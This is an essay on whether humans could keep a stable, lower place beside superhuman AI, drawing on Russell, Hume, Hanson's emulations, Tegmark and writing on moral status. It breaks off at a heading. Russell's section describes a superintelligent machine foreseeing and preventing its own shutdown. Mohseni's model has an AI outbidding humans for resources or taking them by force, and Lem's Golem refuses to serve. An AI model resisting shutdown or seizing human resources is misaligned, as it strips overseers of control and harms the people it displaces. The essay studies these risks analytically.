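# Humans in a hierarchy of intelligences: whether a superhuman AI would leave them a stable place

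## What a ranking of minds means and what a stable place for humans would require

A hierarchy of intelligences is a lasting order of agents by general capability, with some kinds of mind above others. Humans have so far been at the top on Earth, which is why they decide how much forest gorillas keep and whether gorillas survive. Artificial intelligence (AI) may end that position. Researchers call AI human-level if it is about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work, and superhuman if it is far more capable than any human or human organisation across most of that work. Superhuman AI might stand to humans roughly as humans stand to gorillas. What would then become of humans, and could they hold a lower but secure place?

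In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that gorillas, had they accidentally created humans, would probably now wish they had not. He named this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, an online guide to the risks of advanced AI, reproduces his definition of the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Anyone who hopes for a stable place below AI is hoping that humans can lose their supremacy and still keep a good deal of their autonomy, which is conceivable. Nobody has yet seen a more capable kind of mind arrive among humans, so the evidence consists mostly of argument, analogy and formal models.

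### Capability, authority and moral standing

Calling one mind higher than another can mean that the first is more capable, that its decisions bind the other, or that it matters more morally. These meanings are easy to confuse, but the difference matters here because humans could rank below AI in capability without ranking below it in authority or moral standing.

In an ordinary company, less capable people can hold authority over more capable ones. Shareholders who know nothing about the business can vote out managers who know it thoroughly and could outargue them on any point of it. The vote has force because a court will back it and the managers cannot put themselves beyond the court's reach. The example therefore shows only that the less able party can be in charge when the gap in ability is modest and someone stronger than both sides enforces the rule.

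Alan Turing imagined the same separation for machines. In a remark Russell quotes in his Scientific American article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Turing said people might keep machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled. Russell thinks the off switch would probably fail against a superintelligent machine, which would foresee its use and prevent it in order to finish its task. He proposes a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values and which remains uncertain about what those values are. Such a machine would benefit from letting humans switch it off, since a human who reaches for the switch has probably seen a mistake coming. If the design worked, humans would keep authority over a machine much more capable than themselves, but that authority would depend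 on the purpose the designers gave the machine and hardly at all on humans' own strength.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) approach moral standing through the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom two capacities are enough to make someone a full and equal member of society: a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which is roughly an idea of what makes a life worth living. Having more of either capacity does not raise a person's standing. On this view an AI with both would be the moral equal of humans, however much more capable it was, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current systems have them. Other theories may well rank minds by degree. But whichever theory is right, moral standing offers little protection by itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that pigs benefit little from being sentient, even though nobody really disputes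 that they are.

### Levels of AI relative to humans

In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall uses Greek prefixes to name stages of capability that AI might pass through. Hypohuman AI is less capable than humans and under their rule. Hall intends both senses of the prefix, so capability and authority happen to coincide at this stage. Diahuman AI is crossing the human range. Hall avoids "human-equivalent" because different abilities cross that range at different times. When he wrote, chess programs had surpassed humans but AI lagged behind in reading and writing, though language models have since made that example obsolete.

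Epihuman AI lies just above the individual human range. Hall compares it to the ten smartest people one knows, without their egos, each copied a hundred times and all working on one project. He estimates that it might read a book in a second with full comprehension and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. It could do the work of a fairly large company or an academic field, but no single system would disrupt the world much. Hyperhuman AI would be disruptive on that scale. Hall imagines it as a thousand epihuman AIs tightly joined into one intellect, about as productive as the whole human race. Two other terms can apply to AI at any level. Parahuman AI is designed to work closely with people, and allohuman AI has senses or motives unlike those of humans.

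Human-level AI, as defined above, falls late in Hall's diahuman stage, and superhuman AI corresponds to his hyperhuman stage. How long AI would stay near the human level is an open question, and it matters a good deal to whether humans could reach a bargain in time.

### Whether minds fall on one line at all

Hall's stages seem to rank minds on a single scale, but several writers deny that such a scale exists. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could, though its other abilities are weak by comparison. Kelly expects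 AI to develop similarly, with many new kinds of mind that each beat humans at something but none that beats them at everything, because engineering always trades one strength against another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Many goals and environments are possible, and there is no single correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula with different weights would give it a very different score. They expect AI to remain "strange" by human standards, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, with errors that few people would make. They also expect humans to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures.

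Kelly's argument seems right against a single intelligence score, but it does not resolve the gorilla problem. Russell's first answer is that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, so no weighting would be necessary. But he does not need to assume that much. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees still, as Russell puts it, "survive only because we deign to allow it."

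Russell's reply introduces a cruder ranking, based on which side would prevail if the two seriously wanted incompatible things. This ranking doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

A ranking of minds by who would beat whom ranks populations together with their tools. An unarmed person loses to a gorilla, and Transpolitica lists technology, numbers and cunning as the things that reverse the result. Similarly, a brilliant AI without factories, money or allies might beat no one. Kelly has a point that intelligence is only one ingredient of getting things done. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The ranking may also lack a consistent order, because A could beat B and B could beat C without A being able to beat C. This makes no difference with only humans on one side and AI on the other, but it could matter in a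 society with many ranks.

The critics' point about uneven abilities still applies to trade. If AI remains poor at some things humans do well, humans may have something to sell, depending on whether AI needs those things. The chimpanzee's memory for digits has never helped it in dealing with humans, because humans do not need it.

### What "stable" asks for

In this report, an intermediate role means a recognised place for humans below the most capable agents, with resources and some say of their own. Gorillas in a well-guarded park have resources but no say, so they do not have an intermediate role. An arrangement is stable if no party able to end it would gain by ending it, and if this stays true as AI capability grows. The second condition matters because many arrangements that would suit an AI that still needs people might not suit a more capable one.

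Because the test of stability counts only the wishes of those "able to end it", an arrangement that humans want to end but cannot, such as a prison, may be stable. How well humans do is therefore a separate question. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) treats humans and AI as two parties to a bargain and uses two benchmarks. The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before the AI existed, and the disagreement point is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. Bargaining protects a party only down to its disagreement point, which for humans lies below the baseline where the AI can outbid them for land and energy or take these by force. So an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans worse off than they were before the AI existed. Mohseni chose the baseline because people who expect humans and AI to need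 each other also expect humans to end up better off, and does not claim that it is the right standard of fairness.

Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand here for saying that it reliably acts as if it had that goal. Mohseni's model requires only this behavior, whatever the AI's inner states.

### Leverage, care and enforcement

A much more capable AI might lose by ending an arrangement that gives humans a share if humans have leverage, meaning they can withhold things from it or harm it. It might also lose if it gives some weight to human welfare as an end in itself, which Mohseni calls care. If neither is true, a third party might still punish it for breaking the terms.

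Leverage has a simple arithmetic in Mohseni's model. Take one unit of resources. An AI that keeps all of it but loses human help produces only a fraction of its full output, and this fraction, written θ, is its independence. An AI that pays humans a share *x* and keeps their help produces 1 − *x*. If it cares nothing for humans, it will pay only when 1 − *x* is greater than θ. Now let a fight with humans cost the AI a further fraction γ of its full output. Humans can then reach their pre-AI baseline only if

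*x*ₕ < (1 − θ) + γ,

where *x*ₕ is the share that restores the baseline. Suppose that AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that a tenth of them leaves people as well off as before, and suppose that a tenth also keeps human labour and institutions running. An AI that could do 80 per cent of its work alone can afford the price. At 95 per cent it would refuse, unless a fight would cost it more than another 5 per cent.

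The inequality does not include the AI's capability, so a vastly more powerful AI that depended on people just as much could give them just as large a share. The trouble comes from two further assumptions, which Mohseni does not derive. He assumes that independence rises with capability, and that the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. Neither is certain, since new tasks for people might keep appearing, for instance, but both seem likely enough to worry about. Working horses are a precedent, as they largely lost their place once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

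Once humans have lost their leverage, only the AI's care for them can keep them above the baseline in the model. How much care is enough depends on how much the AI values extra resources. If that value grows without limit relative to the resources' value to humans, the weight the AI must give to human welfare approaches the whole of its concern. An AI whose goals are easily satisfied could keep humans above the baseline while giving their welfare much less weight.

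Enforcement might protect humans who are neither powerful nor cared for, as it protects the shareholders in the earlier example when a court is willing and able to act. Mohseni replies that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, whose care then matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is care or something close to it. He concludes that binding institutions "move the alignment question to the enforcer." This goes slightly too far, because a court can protect an orphan's inheritance without caring about the orphan if its members want inheritance in general to be safe. But the enforcer still needs its own reason to enforce the rules, and that reason must last as long as the arrangement does.

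### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume described the situation in 1751 in "Of Justice," the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and he tests the claim by changing one circumstance at a time. Nobody would bother with property if everyone had more than they could want, and promises would be pointless if people were as fond of others as of themselves. In a besieged and starving city, the rules of property lapse. Then he imagines a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment.

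Hume thinks humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage", meaning kind treatment, but not, strictly speaking, justice. Nor could the creatures hold property against such masters: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Society supposes a degree of equality, so a relationship in which one side commands absolutely and the other obeys is not a society.

If humans take the place of Hume's creatures and AI takes the place of his "us", the result is the gorilla problem. The creatures can reason, so the case does not depend on their being too simple to hold rights. They have no leverage because they cannot resist, and no higher authority can enforce rules on their masters. Hume says that only compassion and kindness restrain the masters. This is a limiting case. Humans facing an early human-level AI would be nowhere near it, and much depends on how close they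 would come to it later.

Hume conflates a claim about what the strong owe the weak with a claim about what the strong will do. One can reject the first by adopting the Rawlsian view that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend, which bases a person's entitlements on the capacity for justice and for a conception of the good. Creatures with those capacities would have a right to justice however weak they were. The second claim is harder to reject, because even a sound moral theory does not make anyone comply with it.

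Hume's own examples complicate the picture. He says animals are plainly in this position, but Europeans in the Americas only imagined themselves so far above the native peoples. Because of this belief, they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", so even the kindness that was supposed to remain was lost. Men, when united, had the bodily force to keep women in subjection, yet women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and win a share of the rights of society. They did so by dividing the stronger side, which suggests that it matters whether humans would face one AI or many that disagree.

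In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) thinks that relations between men and women led Hume to add rough equality of power to the conditions of justice. His earlier *Treatise* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. She also finds a gap in his argument, because children hold rights under laws that adults agree on, even though they make no laws and could not enforce any. Being too weak to help make the rules therefore does not by itself put a creature outside their protection. So she reads Hume charitably as making the narrower claim that the rules the strong make for their own purposes may happen to cover the weak, but the weak cannot depend on it.

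## Augmented humans and emulations between ordinary humans and AI

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016), an economist at George Mason University, describes a society in which ordinary humans would depend on the accidental kind of protection that Baier found in Hume. He supposes that the first cheap machines to match people are emulations, or "ems", which are working copies of particular human brains run on computers. He then uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation. His forecasts therefore all depend on one technology, and no ems exist to check them against. But the book describes several ranks of mind in unusual detail, and those ranks result from running costs, without anyone having planned them.

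### How speed becomes rank

An em starts with the memories, habits and style of the person it copies. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for engineers to reorganise beyond a limited set of tweaks, so nobody could make an em much cleverer than its original. But anyone who pays for the hardware could make it faster. Neurons signal far more slowly than electronic circuits, and many brain cells work at once, so he estimated on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that thinking twice as fast would cost an em about twice as much, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further gain would cost more than the last.

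A typical working em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it does about 2.7 years of thinking in one calendar day and completes a thirty-year career in about eleven days. If a human hesitates for ten seconds before answering a question, the em waits nearly three hours of its own time, so the two can talk comfortably only if the em slows down. Because signals can't travel faster than light, ems at this speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay.

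Emulations run fastest in the jobs where speed is most valuable. In a negotiation, the faster side can think through more of the other side's possible replies, so leaders gain more from speed than their subordinates do. Speed also helps when tasks depend closely on one another, because one fast emulation can do them all without explaining anything to a colleague. Overcoming Bias gives the example of a single very fast emulation that writes every part of a large piece of software, or fills the top thousand management posts in a big organisation. Slower emulations do fewer tasks but may do them better. Those that deal with humans run near human speed, and retired ones can run very slowly, which costs almost nothing.

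Ems that often talk to each other need to run at similar speeds, so speeds cluster around a few standard values, each about eight times the next slower one. Hanson expects these clusters to become classes. Faster ems would tend to be richer, own more of the firm and win arguments, and other ems would look up to them. To meet with the boss, a subordinate would temporarily run at the boss's speed, and it might have to let the boss read its feelings directly from its hardware.

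Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence has little force against this ranking, which is by speed. A fast em need not be cleverer than a slow one, but it has eight days to prepare for a meeting while the em one class down has one, and the extra time helps with nearly anything that takes thought.

High rank in this society is rare, and most ems are poor. Wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of hardware costs because employers can copy good workers at will. Most ems are short-lived copies that work on one task for a few hours and then end or retire.

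### Ordinary humans as retirees

In Hanson's scenario, wages fall to about the cost of running an em (a brain emulation). Humans can't live on that, so they stop earning wages. But they start out owning everything the em economy grows from, and Hanson lists land, shares, bonds and patents among the things they could keep. The economy might double every few weeks, and humans would become richer even as their share of it shrank.

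A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose the economy doubles every month and human holdings double every two months. After a year, the economy is 4,096 times larger and human holdings are 64 times larger, so the human share has fallen to 1/64 of what it was. Whether humans are better off depends on what they want to buy. Manufactured goods would be plentiful, but if land prices had risen as fast as the economy, humans could buy only 1/64 as much land as before. In a Q&A with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said he expected ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while."

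Ems might let the owners keep their property for the same reasons that people today do not kill retirees and take their savings. Hanson attributes this restraint partly to social ties and partly to the damage such theft would do to a legal and financial system everyone relies on. Ems do not expect to become human, but they do expect to retire, because minds grow inflexible with age and an em can no longer compete after a few centuries of its own time. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in under four months. Working ems would therefore have their own reason to protect the property of those who no longer work.

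Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent, because ems live through millennia in that time. Hanson reprinted the objection in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* and replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what happens after the year or two that the em era might last. Caplan asked again in Bet On It's *The Age of Em* whether his argument was wrong, and if so why.

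The figure of 40 per cent is probably too high on Caplan's own assumptions. Reaching it in one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed takes about a hundred generations, each lasting only ten years. With thirty-year generations there would be 33 in a calendar year, and the risk would be about 15 per cent, which is still terrible. For humans to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their property for ten calendar years, the risk per generation would have to stay below about 0.03 per cent. Nobody knows the true risk, and it need not be constant, since old institutions sometimes grow harder to overturn. But Caplan is right to measure time as the fastest party experiences it. This most weakens the social ties in Hanson's argument, because an em with a human sister would spend a thousand years away from her in one calendar year.

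Caplan doesn't think that humans would rank below ems. He says that if humans owned most of the em world, ems would dominate them no more than car workers dominate General Motors' shareholders. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* reports that he also expects ems to start out as slaves, because most people would not see them as human and people would choose which brains to copy. That would put the faster minds at the bottom. Hanson read the economics of slavery and found no reason to expect that all ems would be slaves, and he thinks wages near subsistence leave little profit in owning one. As noted earlier, the comparison with shareholders depends on a court the managers cannot escape. A human court that took a month over a case would keep typical ems waiting for 82 years of their time, and they would surely set up their own courts.

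Hanson values the future he predicts mainly for reasons other than the security of humans. When Caplan asked him to rate outcomes from 0 to 10, he gave 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they died out naturally, and 5 to reaching the em stage. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, he would lower the 5 only to 4.9 (Econlib, 2016). That he places so little value on human survival does not make his forecast wrong, but it helps explain why he writes so little about humans in the book.

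Hanson assumed that ems would arrive when AI not based on emulation was less than halfway to human-level ability. That now looks doubtful, because language models have since come much further, while brain emulation has hardly begun. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram. If human ems ever appear, capable AI will probably already exist. Ems would then rank above ordinary humans, because they are faster, but below AI that is just as fast and that engineers can also redesign.

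### Moravec's pensioners and Tegmark's outcomes

The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier described a different kind of retirement for humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected people to enjoy the labour of their robots for a time and then fade away like aged parents, unless they moved their own minds into machines. In *Robot* (1999), ordinary humans last longer. Fully automated companies do all the work, humans tax them, and everyone lives on the proceeds as if retired from birth. Humans also keep a say by writing the laws, which engineers build into the companies' governing motives.

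Hanson's humans live off property that ems have their own reasons to respect, whereas Moravec's live off taxes that machines pay because they were built to obey. Moravec's scheme therefore fails if the machines are built wrong, and he did not expect it to last forever even if they were built right. He also saw augmented humans as a danger to everyone else. Under his scheme, people who wanted to enhance themselves beyond the human range would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including their income and the right to live on Earth, and start again in space with a generous settlement.

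Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, lists twelve possible outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017). Most of them give humans no lasting place below a more capable AI. In some, humans are extinct or nobody builds superintelligence. In "enslaved god", humans control the AI and so stay above it. The "zookeeper" keeps some people alive much as humans keep gorillas, and the "benevolent dictator" looks after people well but makes the decisions. The "gatekeeper" and the "protector god" come closer to giving humans a lasting place, because each leaves them to run most of their own affairs, but only as long as the AI chooses not to interfere.

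Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" is his scenario with a real hierarchy. Machines, ordinary humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live under property law on an Earth divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, which exclude enhanced people as well as AI. As in Hanson's book, the weaker parties' position depends on the stronger ones respecting their property, but Tegmark's superintelligent machines have no obvious equivalent of an em's retirement to give them a reason to do so. His "egalitarian utopia" does without property and gives humans, cyborgs and uploads a guaranteed income, but it contains no superintelligence, so it doesn't show how a lower rank would fare under one.

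Fiction has described the ranks in the most detail. In *Orion's Arm*, a shared science-fiction setting, minds fall on a numbered scale divided by "toposophic" barriers, a term from Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*. Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities* puts ordinary humans and AIs of similar ability at level 0, animals and simple machines below them, and minds that have crossed one or more barriers above them. Those higher minds can readily tell which creatures count as full minds, but nobody at level 0 can follow their explanation of the test. Kindness to animals is considered good conduct, though abuse persists in lawless regions. Lem's Golem is a military computer that refuses to serve and lectures humans instead. It describes gaps between levels of mind across which communication fails, and a more advanced machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people at all. These stories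 aren't evidence, but they illustrate a difficulty that Hanson's world largely avoids. An em can slow down to talk to a human, but humans might be unable to follow a different kind of mind at any speed.

### The case for joining the machines

People who dislike the prospect of retirement could try to move up a rank. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicts conflict when two species want the same thing and only one can have it, in this case dominance "on the planet and beyond". A merge would put humans and machines on one team. Otherwise humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. His tone has since softened. The Nation (2026) compares the essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people and not entities that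 replace them.

Altman describes a conflict over dominance, which would not arise with humans willing to settle for an intermediate role, though they might still compete with AI for land and energy. He also counts close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, but such a friendship would do little to raise a person's rank in the hierarchy.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that there are fewer and fewer things people do better than computers. Daily Maverick quotes him as expecting machines to surpass humans "in every single way". He considers people with smartphones already partly machine, but limited by how slowly they send information to the device with two thumbs. He thinks a fast link to the brain would let them keep up with AI, or at least go along with it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has a similar hope and, according to Fortune (2026),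 predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045.

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, would rather improve human biology. People would use narrow AI to edit their own genes, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to edit better. Selecting and altering embryos would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which is too slow, so he relies on changing the genes of living adults. He expects humanity's future to be "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement". Much of his confidence comes from his belief that the highest intelligence requires consciousness and that digital computers lack it. If unconscious machines can do the same work, as they increasingly do, biological minds lose the advantage he attributes to them.

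Pearce acknowledges that proper trials of radical enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades. Mice with extra copies of one gene for a brain receptor learned better, but they also seemed to feel more pain.

### What interfaces and enhancement can do

Brain interfaces have so far brought patients closer to what healthy people can do, but have not taken anyone past it. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a system that used 256 electrodes implanted in a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. It turned his attempted speech into text with 97.5 per cent of words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000. He used it in conversation at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 160 in ordinary English conversation. Neuralink reported that its first user, who is paralysed, reached 8 bits per second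 in a test of cursor control, against about 10 for its own engineers with a mouse. In January 2026 the company said that 21 people had enrolled in its trials.

Drugs and embryo selection offer only small cognitive gains. Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?*, pooled earlier trials and found average gains of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (about three points on an IQ scale) and 0.12 for modafinil. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic predictors could increase that somewhat. Even so, these methods move a person only slightly within the human range, while a typical working emulation in Hanson's book thinks 1,000 times as fast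 as an ordinary human.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that brain implants would do much for healthy people. Surgery carries risks of infection and bleeding, and a device outside the skull can provide most of the same benefits. The eye already takes in nearly 10 million bits per second, and the slower step is making sense of that data, which an implant would not speed up. Implants also could not simply pass thoughts from one person to another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

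Musk's complaint is mainly about output, which Bostrom's point about the eye does not fully address. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) does address it, estimating that people think and act at about 10 bits per second across activities as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube, although the senses gather about a billion. The paper therefore predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough. An enthusiast can reply that these tasks all pass through one narrow channel, and that a deeper link might tap the many processes that run in parallel beneath it. That is possible, but nobody has shown such a link working.

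### What competition leaves of the human part

If better technology overcomes all of this, the biological part of a merged mind becomes the slow part. In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), Kurzweil said that the non-biological portion would be "a billion times greater than the biological". He meant this as good news, but in Mohseni's terms the machine portion could do without the brain and lose about a billionth of its output. Even if just a tenth of a task must pass through the brain, making the rest infinitely fast speeds up the task only tenfold, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival with no brain in the loop.

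If the machine portion of an augmented human has no goals of its own, the brain could stay in charge however little of the computing it does and however much faster the machine runs, as a driver directs a car while supplying almost none of its power. But the owner would be approving decisions faster than a human can understand them, and competitors who skipped the approval would move ahead. Keeping the owner in charge would require either a law that everyone had to obey or a machine that worked out what its owner wanted and acted on it unasked. A machine that could do that could serve its owner without being surgically connected to the brain.

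Ems face similar pressure even without an interface. Caplan asked why employers would not copy only the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, went further and described minds that competition had altered until they wanted little besides their work. A commenter in the *Orion's Arm* forum thread *Rigorously reasoned sociology of uploads* (2023) expected uploaded people to enhance themselves so quickly that those who stayed recognisably human would be a small minority. Bostrom suggested that firms might replace whole ems with specialised modules, leaving a wealthy economy in which nobody is conscious to enjoy it.

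Hanson answers that people have already varied a lot through history in how hard they work and how much they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and they were plainly human. He also thinks brains are too tangled for engineers to strip out large capacities, so he expects inclinations towards things like art and parenting to weaken but not disappear. This is a fair reply for an era that lasts a year or two. It is weaker over longer periods, because it depends on brains staying hard to understand, and ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have a great deal of time to study them.

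Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that a successful merge would end the human species. Pearce would answer that successors who are also our descendants are a continuation of it. People can reasonably disagree, but the question concerns only those who merge. Anyone who refuses to merge, or cannot afford to, remains an ordinary human and ranks below the merged humans as well as the AI.

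### Whom a middle rank would protect

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that those in the middle of the hierarchy would protect those at the bottom out of self-interest. He made the argument to Daniel Filan (2026) in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He imagines humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them, A, B and C, in rising order of ability. If B and C took everything from the humans because humans had become useless, A would see that it could be next. Assadi thinks A will also become useless one day and will want to keep its property, so it has reason to oppose the theft now. The AIs in his example could equally be emulations or augmented humans.

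Filan objects that the stronger AIs could rob only those who are no longer useful. A still does some of the work, so they could rob the humans and leave A alone. Assadi's answer depends on A expecting to become obsolete, which Filan finds plausible as long as AI keeps improving. Assadi adds that even a top rank in no danger of replacement might hesitate to rob the humans, because frightened workers could strike or demand higher wages. Filan then imagines a top rank that does 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs that do the other 40. The top rank could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their computers, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Neither claims to know how hard computers will be to break by then.

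The argument works best where individuals expect to move down the ranks themselves. Hanson's ems do, since every working em will become a slow retiree if it lasts long enough. Augmented humans might not, because someone whose implants keep improving has no particular reason to fear becoming ordinary again, and so no selfish reason to care how ordinary people live. If implants often failed, or if people lost their enhancements when they stopped paying for them, augmented humans would have such a reason and ordinary humans would be safer.

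The middle rank can also seek safety through rules that specifically protect it. Middle-class reformers in Britain campaigned with the support of working people before the Reform Act of 1832, but the Act gave the vote to many middle-class men and left most workers without it. Many urban working men did not get the vote until 1867. An augmented class could make a similar bargain with AI that leaves out ordinary humans, and might defend it by claiming that enhanced minds count for more morally.

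Augmented people would at least remember being ordinary, and many would have parents or friends who still were. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans but no respect. Such affection may be worth more to ordinary humans than the self-interest Assadi describes, because it doesn't end when they stop being useful, though it would have to last through a great deal of subjective time.

Assadi also asks why humans could not keep upgrading themselves and stay useful. Filan replies that brains did not evolve to be easy to update, while engineers can design AI to be, so even an uploaded human may improve more slowly. Augmented humans would then be falling towards the bottom of the hierarchy too. They would have a motive to protect those already there but would lose the means to do so, because a strike would be no threat once AI no longer needed their work.

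## Whether more capable minds would count for more morally

If an augmented class claimed that its minds mattered more than ordinary ones, that would be a claim about moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people think ordinary adult humans all have the same status, which philosophers call full moral status, and that animals have some status but less. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) illustrates the difference with a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless someone diverts it onto five sheep. Most people would divert it.

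Since about 2009, philosophers have debated whether any being could stand above humans in moral status as humans stand above sheep. They have mostly had enhanced humans in mind. "Post-persons" are beings enhanced so far that their moral status is higher than a person's, and "mere persons" are everyone left below them. The arguments don't depend on the higher mind having started out human, so they also apply to any AI that has interests of its own. Whether an AI could have such interests is a separate dispute.

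### Thresholds and scales

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Allen Buchanan (2009) treats personhood as a threshold. The right to vote works the same way, since someone of 60 is no more entitled to vote than someone of 20. A being counts as a person if it can act on reasons, or if it can hold others accountable and answer for itself, however well it does these things. Some people reason much better than others, yet hardly anyone concludes that good reasoners have a stronger right not to be killed. Improving the capacity further would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". The Rawlsian view that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply to AI also uses a threshold.

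Buchanan also asks what a higher threshold would be like. He grants that failing to imagine one does not prove it impossible, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes the threshold. David DeGrazia (2012), in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, reports that in a later exchange Buchanan still doubted there could be post-persons and took accountability for reasons to be the property that matters.

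The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguishes strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement raises a being's moral status, from weak ones, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. This distinction weakens the argument from human equality. Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?*, explains weak thresholds with a Spanish school that has introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class can vary a good deal and still belong in it, but a student who improves enough will move up.

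Human equality is as consistent with a weak threshold as with a strong one, because the gap between the best and worst human reasoners may be too small to matter morally. Buchanan can still reply that nobody has given a good reason to expect another, higher threshold.

### What a higher status might consist in

Common-sense morality treats persons as inviolable, which means that nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit others. If that protection were absolute, no being could have more of it. Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that few people believe it is absolute. Suppose everyone agreed that killing one innocent person is permissible if nothing else will save about a thousand others from being murdered. A higher status could then change how many must be saved to justify a killing. It might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save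 900 or 950 "supra-persons" (McMahan's word for post-persons), while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacity would not raise anyone's moral status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when evolution improved several animal capacities together, and further improvement might produce another new capacity. Supra-persons might, for example, have the strong kind of free will that many people believe sets humans above animals and many philosophers think humans lack. Or they might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than humans, who rely on empathy.

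The free-will example at least meets Buchanan's request for a description, though this kind of free will may be incoherent. The example of shared experience is less persuasive. A better moral agent may deserve more trust, and perhaps more authority, but people do not usually think it worse to murder a saint than anyone else.

McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but his worry about consistency is harder to dismiss. He defines supra-persons as exceeding humans by more than humans exceed the most capable animals. If a gap that large made no difference to moral status, it is hard to see why the smaller gap between humans and animals should make so much. A single threshold with humans just above it strikes him as "too congenial to be true". Buchanan can answer that humans and supra-persons can both give and ask for reasons, whereas animals cannot do so at all. But infants and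 some severely disabled people cannot do so either, and most people give them full status. Anyone who bases human status on accountability therefore has to explain what protects these people, and if that explanation is different enough from accountability, it might protect animals too.

### Agar's argument from three ranks

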